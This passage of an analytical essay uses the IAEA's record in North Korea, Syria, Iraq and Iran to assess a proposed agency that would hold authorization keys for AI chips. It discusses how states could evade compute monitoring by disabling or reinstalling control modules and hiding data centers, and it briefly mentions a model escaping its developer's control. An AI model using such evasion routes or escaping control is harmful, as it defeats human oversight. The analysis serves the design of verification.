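The comprehensive agreement has always given the agency one way to reach an undeclared place, the special inspection. The agency may request one if the information from a state and from routine inspections is not enough for it to do its job, and the inspection can go beyond the usual locations. The state has to agree to the visit, but if the Board declares it essential and urgent, the state must comply. The one confirmed special inspection took place in Romania in 1992, at the new government's invitation.

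North Korea was the first real test. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single run in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and laboratories worked out when the separations had taken place. Plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the age is approximately

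t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R) ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + R) years

Ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16 would give ages of about one, two and three years, which would mean the plutonium had been separated more than once. The real samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. It had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, but the samples could not show how much.

North Korea's nuclear waste might have shown how much plutonium it had separated. US satellite images showed two apparent waste sites near the reactor at Yongbyon, and somebody had tried to disguise one of them. In February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites, and the Board looked at the images and supported him. North Korea called the sites military and refused, and the Board found it in non-compliance that April. The inspectors never got into either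 site, and the agency never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated by then.

The agency did not request a special inspection in Syria, although Pierre Goldschmidt and others publicly urged it to. After Israel bombed the suspected reactor, Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. They found man-made uranium particles, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. For the next three years, Syria kept inspectors away from the site and from three others that might have been connected to it.

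The agency probably had several reasons not to demand a special inspection in Syria. Syria would probably refuse, as North Korea had, and it had already cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Support on the Board was also uncertain, as the divided vote on Syria later showed. By May 2011 the agency had concluded without another visit that the bombed building was very likely a reactor, which was enough for the Board. Goldschmidt's side had a good argument too, because a power that the agency does not use even in so strong a case is unlikely to deter the next state. Inspectors did not sample the three other sites until 2024, and they found uranium particles at one of them.

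In both cases the agency found a violation but did not get the facts it wanted. That may be enough for a board deciding whether to condemn a state. A signer needs more, because it cannot tell from a refusal alone whether a closed building contains a dangerous AI system or an embarrassing one, and it would have to decide about everyone's chips based on that refusal.

### Which tools would work on chips

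Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, covering both model development and computing power. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She sorted the tools by the agency's three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news and satellite images. She then judged each tool by its complexity, whether governments would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

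Of the three examples she discusses in detail, she rates the IAEA's database of public information the easiest to copy. It collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. An AI program ranks their relevance, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries. A research group could build one for AI without permission. She gives voluntary reporting a middle rating, because AI companies already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more. She gives the lowest rating to the physical inventory listing, an itemized list of all the nuclear material at a facility. For AI this would be a confidential list of the hardware in a data center, and nobody now has the authority to demand one.

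These ratings measure how soon somebody could start using a tool, not how much a signer would learn from it. Krawec rates the inventory so low because there is no central authority. An agency that held a key would be that authority, and it would need the inventory most. Public information would be a useful supplement because it could draw attention to a large building with a new power line, but it could not show whether the modules inside were intact.

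Many of the other tools depend on measuring nuclear material, as Krawec notes, and have no obvious use for chips. The most serious loss would be environmental sampling. Uranium dust can remain in a building as evidence for decades, but a chip leaves no such residue to show what it calculated. If an operator reinstalled a disabled module before the inspectors arrived, the only evidence might be a mark on the hardware or a gap in a log. Two hours' notice gives an enrichment plant little time to hide its activity, but it might be ample time to hide what a computer was doing.

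Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from AI hardware instead of from the IAEA. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance on its own:

- security features in the chips, which could log what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work
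- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The technical layers could reveal far more than the other three, but Baker and colleagues expect states could probably evade them until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that keeps a small, loyal team.

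The nuclear record supports including human sources in verification. In four of the Board's seven non-compliance cases, the first evidence came from an opposition group, a foreign intelligence service or the state itself. Inspectors had help in Iraq too. The agency's own measurements were most impressive after someone had identified a site or a country had granted access. A chip agency would therefore need a safe way for engineers to report a hidden data center, and staff who could check what intelligence services told them. Governments share intelligence selectively, and they would have a strong reason to exaggerate to an agency that could stop their rivals' computers.

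Krawec values overlapping sources, as do Baker and colleagues, because a lie then has to be consistent across several of them. Baker and colleagues also urge caution about any verification tool that can be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. An authorization key would be such a tool if the chip feature that reported on the modules also accepted the signature. A single flaw in that feature could then defeat both the reporting and the authorization.

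### What a signer has to know

Baker and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that a model was trained as its developer claims and has the required properties, without exposing the developer's secrets. They separately want to confirm that nobody has hidden data centers. Enforcement through an all-or-nothing signature does not require most of the first task, because it stops permitted and forbidden uses alike.

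| Fact | Does the signer need it? |
|---|---|
| How many powerful chips exist, with and without modules | Yes, to know how deep a pause would cut |
| Where the large groups of chips are | Yes, so that inspectors can visit them |
| Whether any run without a working module | Yes, because these would keep running in a pause |
| Who uses each chip, and for what | Not to enforce a pause |
| What is inside each company's models | Not to enforce a pause, though some evidence about models is needed to justify one |

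The share of computing power outside the agency's control limits what a pause can achieve. Suppose 6 percent of the world's computing power is in older industrial chips without modules. A pause could still cut computing power by 90 percent if hidden and tampered chips make up no more than another 4 percent, but it could not cut it by 99 percent, however good the inspectors are. An agency that did not know these shares could begin a costly pause and find that it slowed dangerous work much less than expected.

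Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, because they come from a small number of factories and each chip can carry a serial number. If factories had shipped 5 million chips, and owners could show 4.9 million and prove that they had scrapped 60,000, then 40,000 would be missing. A gap in plutonium accounts can be a measurement error caused by powder left in a pipe, but the missing chips must have been lost, stolen, hidden or recorded wrongly. The count would still miss chips from any factory that stayed outside the scheme, just as Iraq's accounts missed Tarmiya.

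Inspectors would not have to open every machine. The IAEA checks large stores by drawing a random sample, and the same formula would work here. To have a probability of 1 − β of finding at least one bad item when d out of N are bad, inspectors need to check about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

items. If a data center has 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them have disabled modules, a check of about 300 chips has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 100 are disabled, the inspectors have to check about 2,950. This is manageable, provided that the operator cannot steer them away from the bad chips and that a test can reliably tell a good module from a bad one. No such test exists yet for the modules in Buterin's sketch.

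Finding undeclared chips is the hard part, but a pause would make it somewhat easier. Normally, a hidden data center looks much like any other large user of electricity. During a pause, most AI data centers should be nearly idle, so one that still drew full power would need an explanation. Krawec suggests research on using thermal images to estimate energy use. Older chips and ordinary computing would still produce heat, so inspectors would need a list of these exceptions before the pause began. The method would also detect cheating too late to prevent its first weeks.

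To decide when to refuse, the signers would need evidence that no inventory can provide. They would have to know, for instance, that a model had escaped its developer's control or that several laboratories were close to a system nobody could contain. That evidence would have to come from tests, incident reports and people inside the companies.

### Powers that states have to accept

The IAEA got its strongest standing powers, those in the Additional Protocol, only after Iraq's undeclared nuclear program had embarrassed it. North Korea soon provided a second reason for them, but states still took six years to agree on a text, and each could decide whether to accept it. The United States had pushed for the protocol and signed its own in June 1998, but did not bring it into force until January 2009. Guinea signed in 2011 and brought its protocol into force in 2026.

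A chip agency that started with a weak agreement might be unable to strengthen it until it had a scandal of its own. With AI, that scandal could be the disaster the agency was supposed to prevent. Its founders should therefore write short-notice access to undeclared sites into the first treaty, even if fewer governments joined at first.

An agency holding AI compute keys might have an advantage that the IAEA lacked in 1997. Manufacturers would install the modules, so the few governments that control chip production could make them standard without waiting for every buyer's government to ratify an agreement. But each government with data centers on its territory would still have to agree to let inspectors enter buildings there, and Saudi Arabia has just shown that a state with something valuable to offer can obtain sensitive technology without agreeing to such access.

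## Iraq 2002–03: accurate findings under pressure

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far more access in Iraq than an Additional Protocol allows. The United States was preparing to invade, arguing in part that Iraq was again trying to build nuclear weapons. Within four months the agency reported that it had found no sign of this. The agency was right, but the United States, which pays the largest share of the agency's budget, invaded anyway. This is the most direct test of whether the Secretariat can stand by its findings when a powerful government wants different ones.

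### The inspectors return

IAEA inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 until December 1998, when they left just before American and British air strikes. For nearly four years, the agency had little information beyond satellite images. In *Resolution 1441*, adopted on November 8, 2002, the UN Security Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and offered it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to declare all its weapons programs, and inspections had to resume within 45 days. Inspectors could immediately enter any building, including presidential palaces, stop traffic around a site, and interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country.

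The IAEA, under Director General Mohamed ElBaradei, dealt with nuclear weapons. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by ElBaradei's predecessor at the IAEA, Hans Blix, dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. UNMOVIC provided transport and office space for both bodies, and experts sometimes joined each other's teams, but each body reported its own conclusions.

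Inspections began on November 27. The IAEA's running totals were:

| Date in 2003 | Inspections | Locations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | 139 | 106 |
| March 7 | 218 | 141 |
| March 17 | 237 | 148 |

The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) gives the final totals. Teams averaged only 14 inspectors and other experts, but they searched more than 1,600 buildings, nearly always without warning. They drove about 8,000 kilometers with radiation detectors, sampled rivers, and copied 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and procurement offices. UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites by the end of February, according to a UN release carried by Scoop (2003).

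Iraq let the IAEA into every site it asked to see, without delay. Private interviews were much harder to get. The first scientists refused to talk without an Iraqi official present, and later ones insisted on taping the conversation. Of the 17 people the agency interviewed under its new powers, only two spoke alone and without a tape. The Council's power to order Iraq to permit private interviews did not remove witnesses' fear of their own government.

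ElBaradei told the Council on January 27 that the agency had so far found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. In the statement, published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace". On March 7 he reported no evidence "or plausible indication" of a revival. Blix told the same meeting that his remaining work would take months, according to the United Nations.

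The UN withdrew all its inspectors from Iraq on March 17, 2003, after a warning of military action, and the invasion began three days later. The IAEA later wrote that it had needed another two to three months to give credible assurance, and that some uncertainty would have remained even then.

A body that had to decide every week whether to sign would have made about 15 decisions during those inspections, and around ten more before the IAEA was ready to commit itself. It could not have waited for proof that met the standard ElBaradei wanted.

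### The aluminum tubes

The main evidence for a revived program was Iraq's attempt to buy more than 100,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. The physicist David Albright (2003) recounted that President George W. Bush and senior officials widely described them as key parts for gas centrifuges. A gas centrifuge is a rapidly spinning cylinder that separates uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. Iraq said it wanted the tubes for 81-millimeter artillery rockets, which it had copied from an Italian model.

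American experts disagreed about the tubes. The CIA thought they were too precisely made for cheap rockets. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had the most expertise in centrifuges, thought they were more likely meant for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

The IAEA investigated both possible uses. Its inspectors visited the rocket factories and stores, took samples of the tubes, questioned staff and read the contracts. Iraq also handed over designs, purchase records and committee minutes, which explained why the tubes' specifications were so precise. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and successive committees changed the specifications to try to improve the rockets.

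The agency brought in centrifuge manufacturing specialists from several countries to assess whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges. They judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could have carried out the considerable redesign this required. They also examined magnets that Iraq had bought, because some centrifuges use magnetic bearings, and found that none of the 12 declared types could be used directly in such a bearing.

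In January ElBaradei said the tubes seemed consistent with rockets and would not suit centrifuges "unless modified". In its March 7 update, 100 days after inspections began, the IAEA concluded more firmly that Iraq had probably not wanted the tubes for centrifuges. ElBaradei had also told the Council that trying to buy such tubes broke a UN resolution, whatever they were for, so the agency was not simply taking Iraq's side.

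### The Niger documents

The second claim was that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger, where it had bought some in the early 1980s. On September 24, 2002, the British government published a dossier saying that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA asked that month for the evidence, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*. In October an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that appeared to record a sale of 500 tons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, State Department analysts already suspected that month that the papers were fake. In January ElBaradei told the Council that he did not have enough information on the subject and would appreciate more. The next day Bush repeated the British claim in his State of the Union address.

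The United States gave the IAEA the papers in February. Jacques Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, and his team recognized them as forgeries within a few hours. A letter dated October 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another paper mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The team compared the letterheads, formats and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and outside experts agreed with its conclusion. *Who Lied to Whom?* (The New Yorker, 2003) quotes an official as saying that somebody had taken old letterheads and signatures and "cut and pasted".

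ElBaradei announced the result on March 7. Four days later, in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), the CIA wrote that it did not dispute the finding. The IAEA pointed out in its April report that a forged contract did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium, and the British government maintained that it had other intelligence.

The analysis took hours, but getting the papers took more than four months. If the papers had described an AI system out of its developer's control, an agency signing weekly might have faced about 20 decisions while a government withheld the evidence. Or the government might have handed it over on a Thursday, too late to check before Friday's signature. To help with both problems, the agency could refuse to consider any accusation until the accuser had handed over the underlying evidence, and it could keep a few people on call to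 test it. But faked computer logs might be harder to expose than a letter with the wrong minister's name on it.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, ElBaradei asked for his inspectors to return, arguing that the IAEA was still the only organization with legal powers to verify Iraq's nuclear activities (UN News, *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible*). The United States gave the search to its own team, the Iraq Survey Group. Unlike the IAEA's inspectors, the group could search an occupied country, read the fallen government's files and question its leaders in prison. It published its main report in the autumn of 2004, with key findings in *Regime Strategic Intent* and other chapters.

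| Question | IAEA, March and April 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Had Iraq revived its nuclear weapons program? | No evidence, but the review was unfinished | No. It ended the program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
| What were the tubes for? | Rockets, on all the evidence found | Rockets were the best explanation |
| Had Iraq sought uranium abroad? | The Niger papers were forged, and there was no indication of attempted imports since 1990 | No evidence of it after 1991. Iraq had turned down the one offer the group found |
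| Could Iraq still build a bomb? | Its industry and expertise had declined badly | Its ability had decayed steadily since 1991 |

The group confirmed the IAEA's reasons as well as its conclusion. It did find some oddities in the explanation that the tubes were for rockets. Shortly before the war, for example, Iraq had accepted cruder, locally made tubes while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The group attributed this to bureaucratic momentum and pressure from superiors, and none of the officials it questioned admitted to any use other than rockets.

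The agency had, however, missed documents and components that the former head of the centrifuge program had kept since 1991. He had buried them in his garden and gave them up only after the invasion. They would have been useful in starting a program but did not amount to an active one. Several senior Iraqis also told the group that they had expected Saddam Hussein to resume nuclear work once sanctions ended. Inspectors who look for buildings and equipment will tend to miss small objects and future intentions. This would be a serious gap for a compute agency, because a trained AI model fits on a few storage drives.

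UNMOVIC had the harder task. The survey group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and apparently its biological weapons by 1992. Blix had said that Iraq could not show what had become of these weapons, not that they still existed. He was right, because Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret and without proper records. UNMOVIC also found that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometers, and it was supervising their destruction when the inspectors had to leave.

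The IAEA had the same difficulty with HMX, an explosive that can set off a nuclear weapon. In 1998 it had left 228 tonnes under seal in Iraq. When inspectors returned, Iraq said it had moved 32 tonnes elsewhere for civilian uses such as mining. The inspectors followed the paperwork and found traces of HMX at the declared sites, but they had no technical way to measure how much had been detonated. Similarly, a developer ordered to delete a dangerous model could show inspectors an empty drive but could not easily prove that no copy existed.

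### The campaign against ElBaradei

American officials responded to the IAEA mostly by citing its past record. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council on March 7 that in 1991 the agency had been days away from clearing Iraq. On March 16 Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was "frankly" wrong and that the agency had consistently underestimated Saddam Hussein. They had a point about the period before 1991, when inspectors missed a large secret program. But Cheney identified no error in the agency's work on the tubes, and by then the CIA had accepted its finding on Niger.

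The pressure became more personal after the war. In December 2004 the Washington Post, citing unnamed American officials, reported that the administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats. The Post said officials were searching the transcripts for material that might help remove him, but had found no evidence of wrongdoing. The administration did not confirm the report. By then it objected mainly to his handling of Iran, which it thought too lenient, and only partly to his work on Iraq.

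The United States also tried to deny ElBaradei a third term, arguing that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two. It approached possible replacements, including Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, but nobody ran against him. Twelve votes on the Board would have blocked him, but the United States could not find 11 other members to join it. It dropped its opposition in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him without a vote. In October he and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The chair of the Nobel committee denied that the award was a rebuke to the United States, though many people took it as one.

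José Bustani, who led another inspectorate, the OPCW, had tried to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have brought his inspectors into the country. The United States accused him of mismanagement. In April 2002, less than two years after his unanimous reappointment, member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he was not reinstated.

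Bustani believed that Washington wanted him gone because inspections would have weakened its case for war. The United States denied this, and the full reasons remain in dispute. Even so, his dismissal suggests that ElBaradei's position was less secure than the Nobel prize might imply. Both men had legal guarantees of independence, but ElBaradei also had enough governments willing to vote for him. The members of an agency with a compute key should not be able to vote out its head mid-term unless an independent tribunal has found serious misconduct.

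### Spies among the earlier inspectors

Iraq had its own reasons to distrust inspectors. UNMOVIC's predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), started work in 1991 and used many experts on loan from governments. Iraq often accused it of spying for the United States.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that UNSCOM had listened to Iraqi radio traffic to find out how Iraq hid its weapons, and that American intelligence had helped with the equipment and decoding. The same conversations revealed how Saddam Hussein's guards protected him, which was valuable to the United States because it wanted him overthrown. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had also hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling UNSCOM. Reports suggested that the United States used information from these operations to choose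 targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

UNSCOM never returned, partly because the disclosures made it easier for Iraq's supporters on the Council to insist on a new organization. Iraq had also blocked inspections long before the disclosures. When the Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, it made the inspectors UN employees. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but said that the inspectors must not give them any in return.

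The rule is sensible but has a drawback, because governments share more secrets when they get something in return. The IAEA repeatedly asked states for leads in 2002 and 2003. It noticed an improvement towards the end, but wrote that the information "remained limited".

An agency inspecting AI data centers would be even more attractive to spies than UNSCOM was. Its files would show where each country's most powerful computers were and how their owners protected them. If the control modules sent reports to the agency, an intelligence service might try to hide its own equipment in the reporting system, as the United States reportedly did with the cameras in Iraq. If even one such device were found, every government would have a respectable reason to remove its modules. The agency could lower the risk by letting host countries examine its instruments before installation.

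### How impressive was the IAEA's success?

The favorable reading is that technical staff examined two specific claims, reached conclusions that their largest funder disliked, and announced them publicly before the war. The survey group, which the same government had set up, later confirmed their conclusions. This is good evidence that the Secretariat can be honest under pressure.

The Iraq case is weaker evidence of skill at finding hidden programs, because there was none to find. A lazy agency that always reported finding nothing would have reached the same verdict. The IAEA also reached that verdict in 1990, when it was badly wrong. The inspectors' detailed work on the tubes and the forgeries shows that they were not lazy, but we cannot tell from this case how quickly they would have found a well-hidden enrichment plant.

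The inspectors also had a big head start. Between 1991 and 1998 the agency had destroyed Iraq's nuclear facilities, taken its weapons-usable material out of the country and compiled records on its scientists and machines, so in 2002 it could concentrate on what had changed since 1998. A compute agency's first inspectors would have no such records unless chip manufacturers supplied them.

Iraq was also an unusually weak target. War and sanctions had ruined much of its industry, and fewer than a third of its former centrifuge researchers still worked for the company that had succeeded their group. In February 2001 Powell himself had called containment of Iraq "a successful policy", according to the Arms Control Association's chronology of the uranium claim. By early 2003 a large army was gathering at the border, which probably explains much of Iraq's cooperation. No one could put comparable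 pressure on the United States or China to open their data centers.

The IAEA also did not stand alone. France, Germany, Russia and China opposed the rush to war, and the American government's own centrifuge experts had doubted the claim about the tubes. ElBaradei needed courage to contradict Washington, but he would have needed more if all the great powers had agreed with it. An agency holding AI compute keys might face that situation if the United States and China both opposed a pause.

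The findings probably had some effect, though they did not prevent the war. On March 17, the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a second resolution because they could not get enough votes, and France had threatened a veto. Reports that inspections were working gave undecided governments a reason to hold out. The invasion went ahead without the explicit approval its sponsors had sought, which reduced their support abroad but made little difference to Iraqis.

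### If nobody could ignore the inspectors

The Bush administration could call ElBaradei mistaken and go to war anyway, and the invasion began 13 days after his March report. Its most serious known effort to remove him came more than a year later. By contrast, a government that needed a signature to keep its data centers running would have to influence the decision beforehand, so it would try from the start to choose the signers, listen to their calls and threaten their careers.

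The pressure would also be constant. Suppose a signer held firm in 99 out of 100 weeks. If the weeks were independent, the chance of giving in at least once in a year would be

1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 0.41

or 41 percent. Real people are more consistent than this, and somebody who has resisted ten times will probably resist again. But a government would need only one success at the right moment, and it could keep trying at little cost.

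Governments would sometimes press the agency to withhold its signature. In 2003 the most powerful government wanted inspectors to find a danger, and a country that was losing the AI race might want the same. Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, a single refusal would stop the chips, so a forgery like the Niger papers would be more dangerous if used by someone who wanted a pause than by someone who wanted to prevent one.

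Real power might bring the agency stronger legal guarantees than the IAEA has, but it seems unlikely to reduce the pressure on it. One could argue that governments largely left ElBaradei to defend himself in public because little depended on his reports, whereas every country with a large AI industry would want the signers to be beyond any rival's control. But the same governments would each want a private exception to the rules they had agreed on.

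ElBaradei's best defense was that other people could check his work. He explained in public how the agency had tested the tubes and the papers, and within days even the CIA agreed with him about the papers. A signer could protect itself similarly by publishing its reasons whenever it refused, along with as much of the evidence as it could safely release. With AI, it may be able to release little, because the details that would convince outsiders that a system is dangerous might also help someone build another.

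## Iran: verification under defiance and attack

Iran has granted and withdrawn inspectors' access several times since 2003, whereas Iraq let them into every site they asked to see while an army gathered at its border. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged ones. Since a second war began in February 2026, it has let them into only the Bushehr power plant. Iran's case shows how a state can gradually weaken an inspectorate, and how little inspectors can do to protect that state from attack.

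### Access from 2002 to 2022

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974, but routine inspections did not detect the enrichment plant it was building at Natanz. An opposition group revealed the plant in August 2002. When Mohamed ElBaradei visited in February 2003, he saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant and underground halls meant for some 50,000. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant because no nuclear material had arrived, which was correct under the rules it then followed. But it should have declared the centrifuge tests it had run with uranium at a workshop in Tehran. Iran denied the tests and allowed no sampling at the workshop until August 2003, after it had renovated the building. The inspectors' swabs still picked up enriched uranium, and Iran admitted the tests in October.

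Iran then applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This let inspectors visit centrifuge workshops and other places without nuclear material. They learned that Iran had left a more advanced centrifuge out of a declaration it had called complete. They also traced most of the highly enriched uranium particles to second-hand parts from Pakistan, which supported Iran's own explanation. They reached Lavisan-Shian in Tehran too late, after Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil.

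Iran stopped applying the protocol when the Board referred the country to the Security Council in February 2006. For the next decade, inspectors measured the uranium at Natanz but had no right to look for undeclared sites. They did not find a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran disclosed it to the IAEA in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France made it public.

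The IAEA was able to monitor Iran most closely under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kg of it, in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council, in a resolution reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), asked the agency to monitor these commitments for as long as they lasted. From January 2016, the agency used instruments to measure enrichment levels continuously, and cameras and seals to track uranium from the mill and centrifuge parts from the workshop. Iran also resumed applying the Additional Protocol. Apart from two small excesses of heavy water, the agency found Iran within the limits until mid-2019, a year after the United States had left the deal.

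Inspectors also used the same access to gather new evidence against Iran. In early 2019 they took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site near Tehran that Israel had publicly identified, and found uranium particles. In 2020, after Iran had refused entry for months, they found more at Varamin and Marivan. The agency could reassure other governments about Iran's declared program while its suspicions about Iran's past activities grew.

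On February 23, 2021, Iran ended all the monitoring that its basic safeguards agreement did not require. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras kept recording, but Iran kept the recordings and would hand them over only if the nuclear deal was revived, which never happened. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution criticizing Iran, Iran removed 27 cameras and left about 40 in place. By May 2025, the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production, according to an archive's summary of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

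Inspectors still visited the declared plants and checked the enriched uranium there. In January 2023 they found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Fordow, which Iran called an accidental fluctuation. But the inspectors could not tell how many centrifuges Iran had built. Later that year Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Iran (2025) called this its sovereign right under the safeguards agreement and a minor matter, given how many inspectors it still accepted.

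During these years Iran cut back monitoring one layer at a time, usually in response to other governments' actions, but never expelled the agency outright. Each time, enough inspection remained for both sides to carry on. A chip agency should expect similar treatment. A state might first stop the control modules from sending reports and then reject particular inspectors, while insisting that it still complied with its core obligations.

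### The assessment of May 2025

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), the Board asked in November 2024 for a full assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran. Grossi delivered it on May 31, 2025. The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. Grossi told the Board that Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers and had tried to "sanitize" the locations, according to the IAEA.

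The agency also reported "no credible indications" of a current program of this kind. US intelligence agreed, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The association thought the evidence of past violations was clear but warned against a Board censure during US-Iran talks, because Iran would probably respond by cooperating less or enriching more.

Iran rejected the assessment in a June 3 reply. It said Varamin had been a plant for extracting sodium sulphate and Turquzabad a depot for goods such as detergents, foodstuffs and scrap. It blamed the uranium particles on sabotage and said it had shown the agency signs of this on May 28. It also objected that much of the case rested on documents and photographs from Israel, an enemy that had assassinated Iranian scientists.

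Sabotage is conceivable, since Israel has sabotaged Iranian nuclear sites before. The source of the documents is also a reason for caution, given the forged Niger papers in the Iraq case. But the agency had its own samples, and Iran also had to explain why all four sites had been altered or demolished. It cited an expressway at Lavisan-Shian, a change of use at Varamin, a landlord's request at Turquzabad and scrap-metal scavengers at Marivan. Any one of these explanations might be true, but it is hard to believe that all four suspect sites were altered for innocent reasons.

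Iran had a stronger legal case for enriching uranium to 60 percent. The NPT does not prohibit it, and the agency was monitoring the stockpile. Other governments were still worried, because no other state without nuclear weapons had produced such material.

### From the June strikes to Bushehr

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on June 13. Israel attacked that day. The agency stopped inspecting, and the visit never took place. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, and the attacks ended two days later. By the end of the month, Grossi had decided to withdraw all his inspectors for their safety.

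On June 25, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the president signed it a week later. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi (2025) replied that national law "may create obligations domestically" but not for the IAEA. He offered to take Iran's security concerns into account as long as the result was compatible with the safeguards agreement.

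On September 9 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Iran also promised a report on the bombed facilities and the material in them. In late September the Security Council's old sanctions resolutions came back into force, on the initiative of Britain, France and Germany. By November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). They had visited none of the bombed sites, and the promised report had not arrived. On November 20, when the Board passed another critical resolution, Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement.

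According to the IAEA, satellite images in February 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the tunnels and offered to begin its checks of the new enrichment plant by examining the plant's design in an office in Tehran. Iran answered that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

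On February 28, two days after Grossi attended talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The agency stopped all field verification. Grossi told the Board's special session on March 2 that the agency could not at first reach Iran's nuclear regulator. He had no indication then that any nuclear installation had been hit (IAEA, 2026). The next day, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz. Later strikes severely damaged a heavy-water plant and destroyed or damaged a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor.

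| Period | Where inspectors could go |
|---|---|
| Until June 12, 2025 | Declared facilities, including the enrichment plants then operating |
| June 13 to late August 2025 | Nowhere |
| Late August 2025 to early 2026 | Bushehr, then most undamaged facilities |
| February 28 to May 31, 2026 | Nowhere |
| June 1–3, 2026 | Bushehr |
| June 4 to September 11, 2026 | Nowhere |
| September 12–15, 2026 | Bushehr |

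Russia built the Bushehr reactor and supplies its fuel. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, writes that inspections continue there because Russia insists on them. This exception suggests that a supplier can sometimes preserve inspectors' access when the agency cannot. But inspectors had little reason to worry about the site where they regained access, because its fuel is enriched to only 4.5 percent.

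### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the latter, and the agency calculated the rest from production records. At 60 percent, the number of significant quantities is

440.9 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10.6

Grossi has likewise said that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs, while stressing that this does not mean Iran has one. Uranium at 60 percent has already had about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, the usual weapons grade, by the standard measure of enrichment effort.

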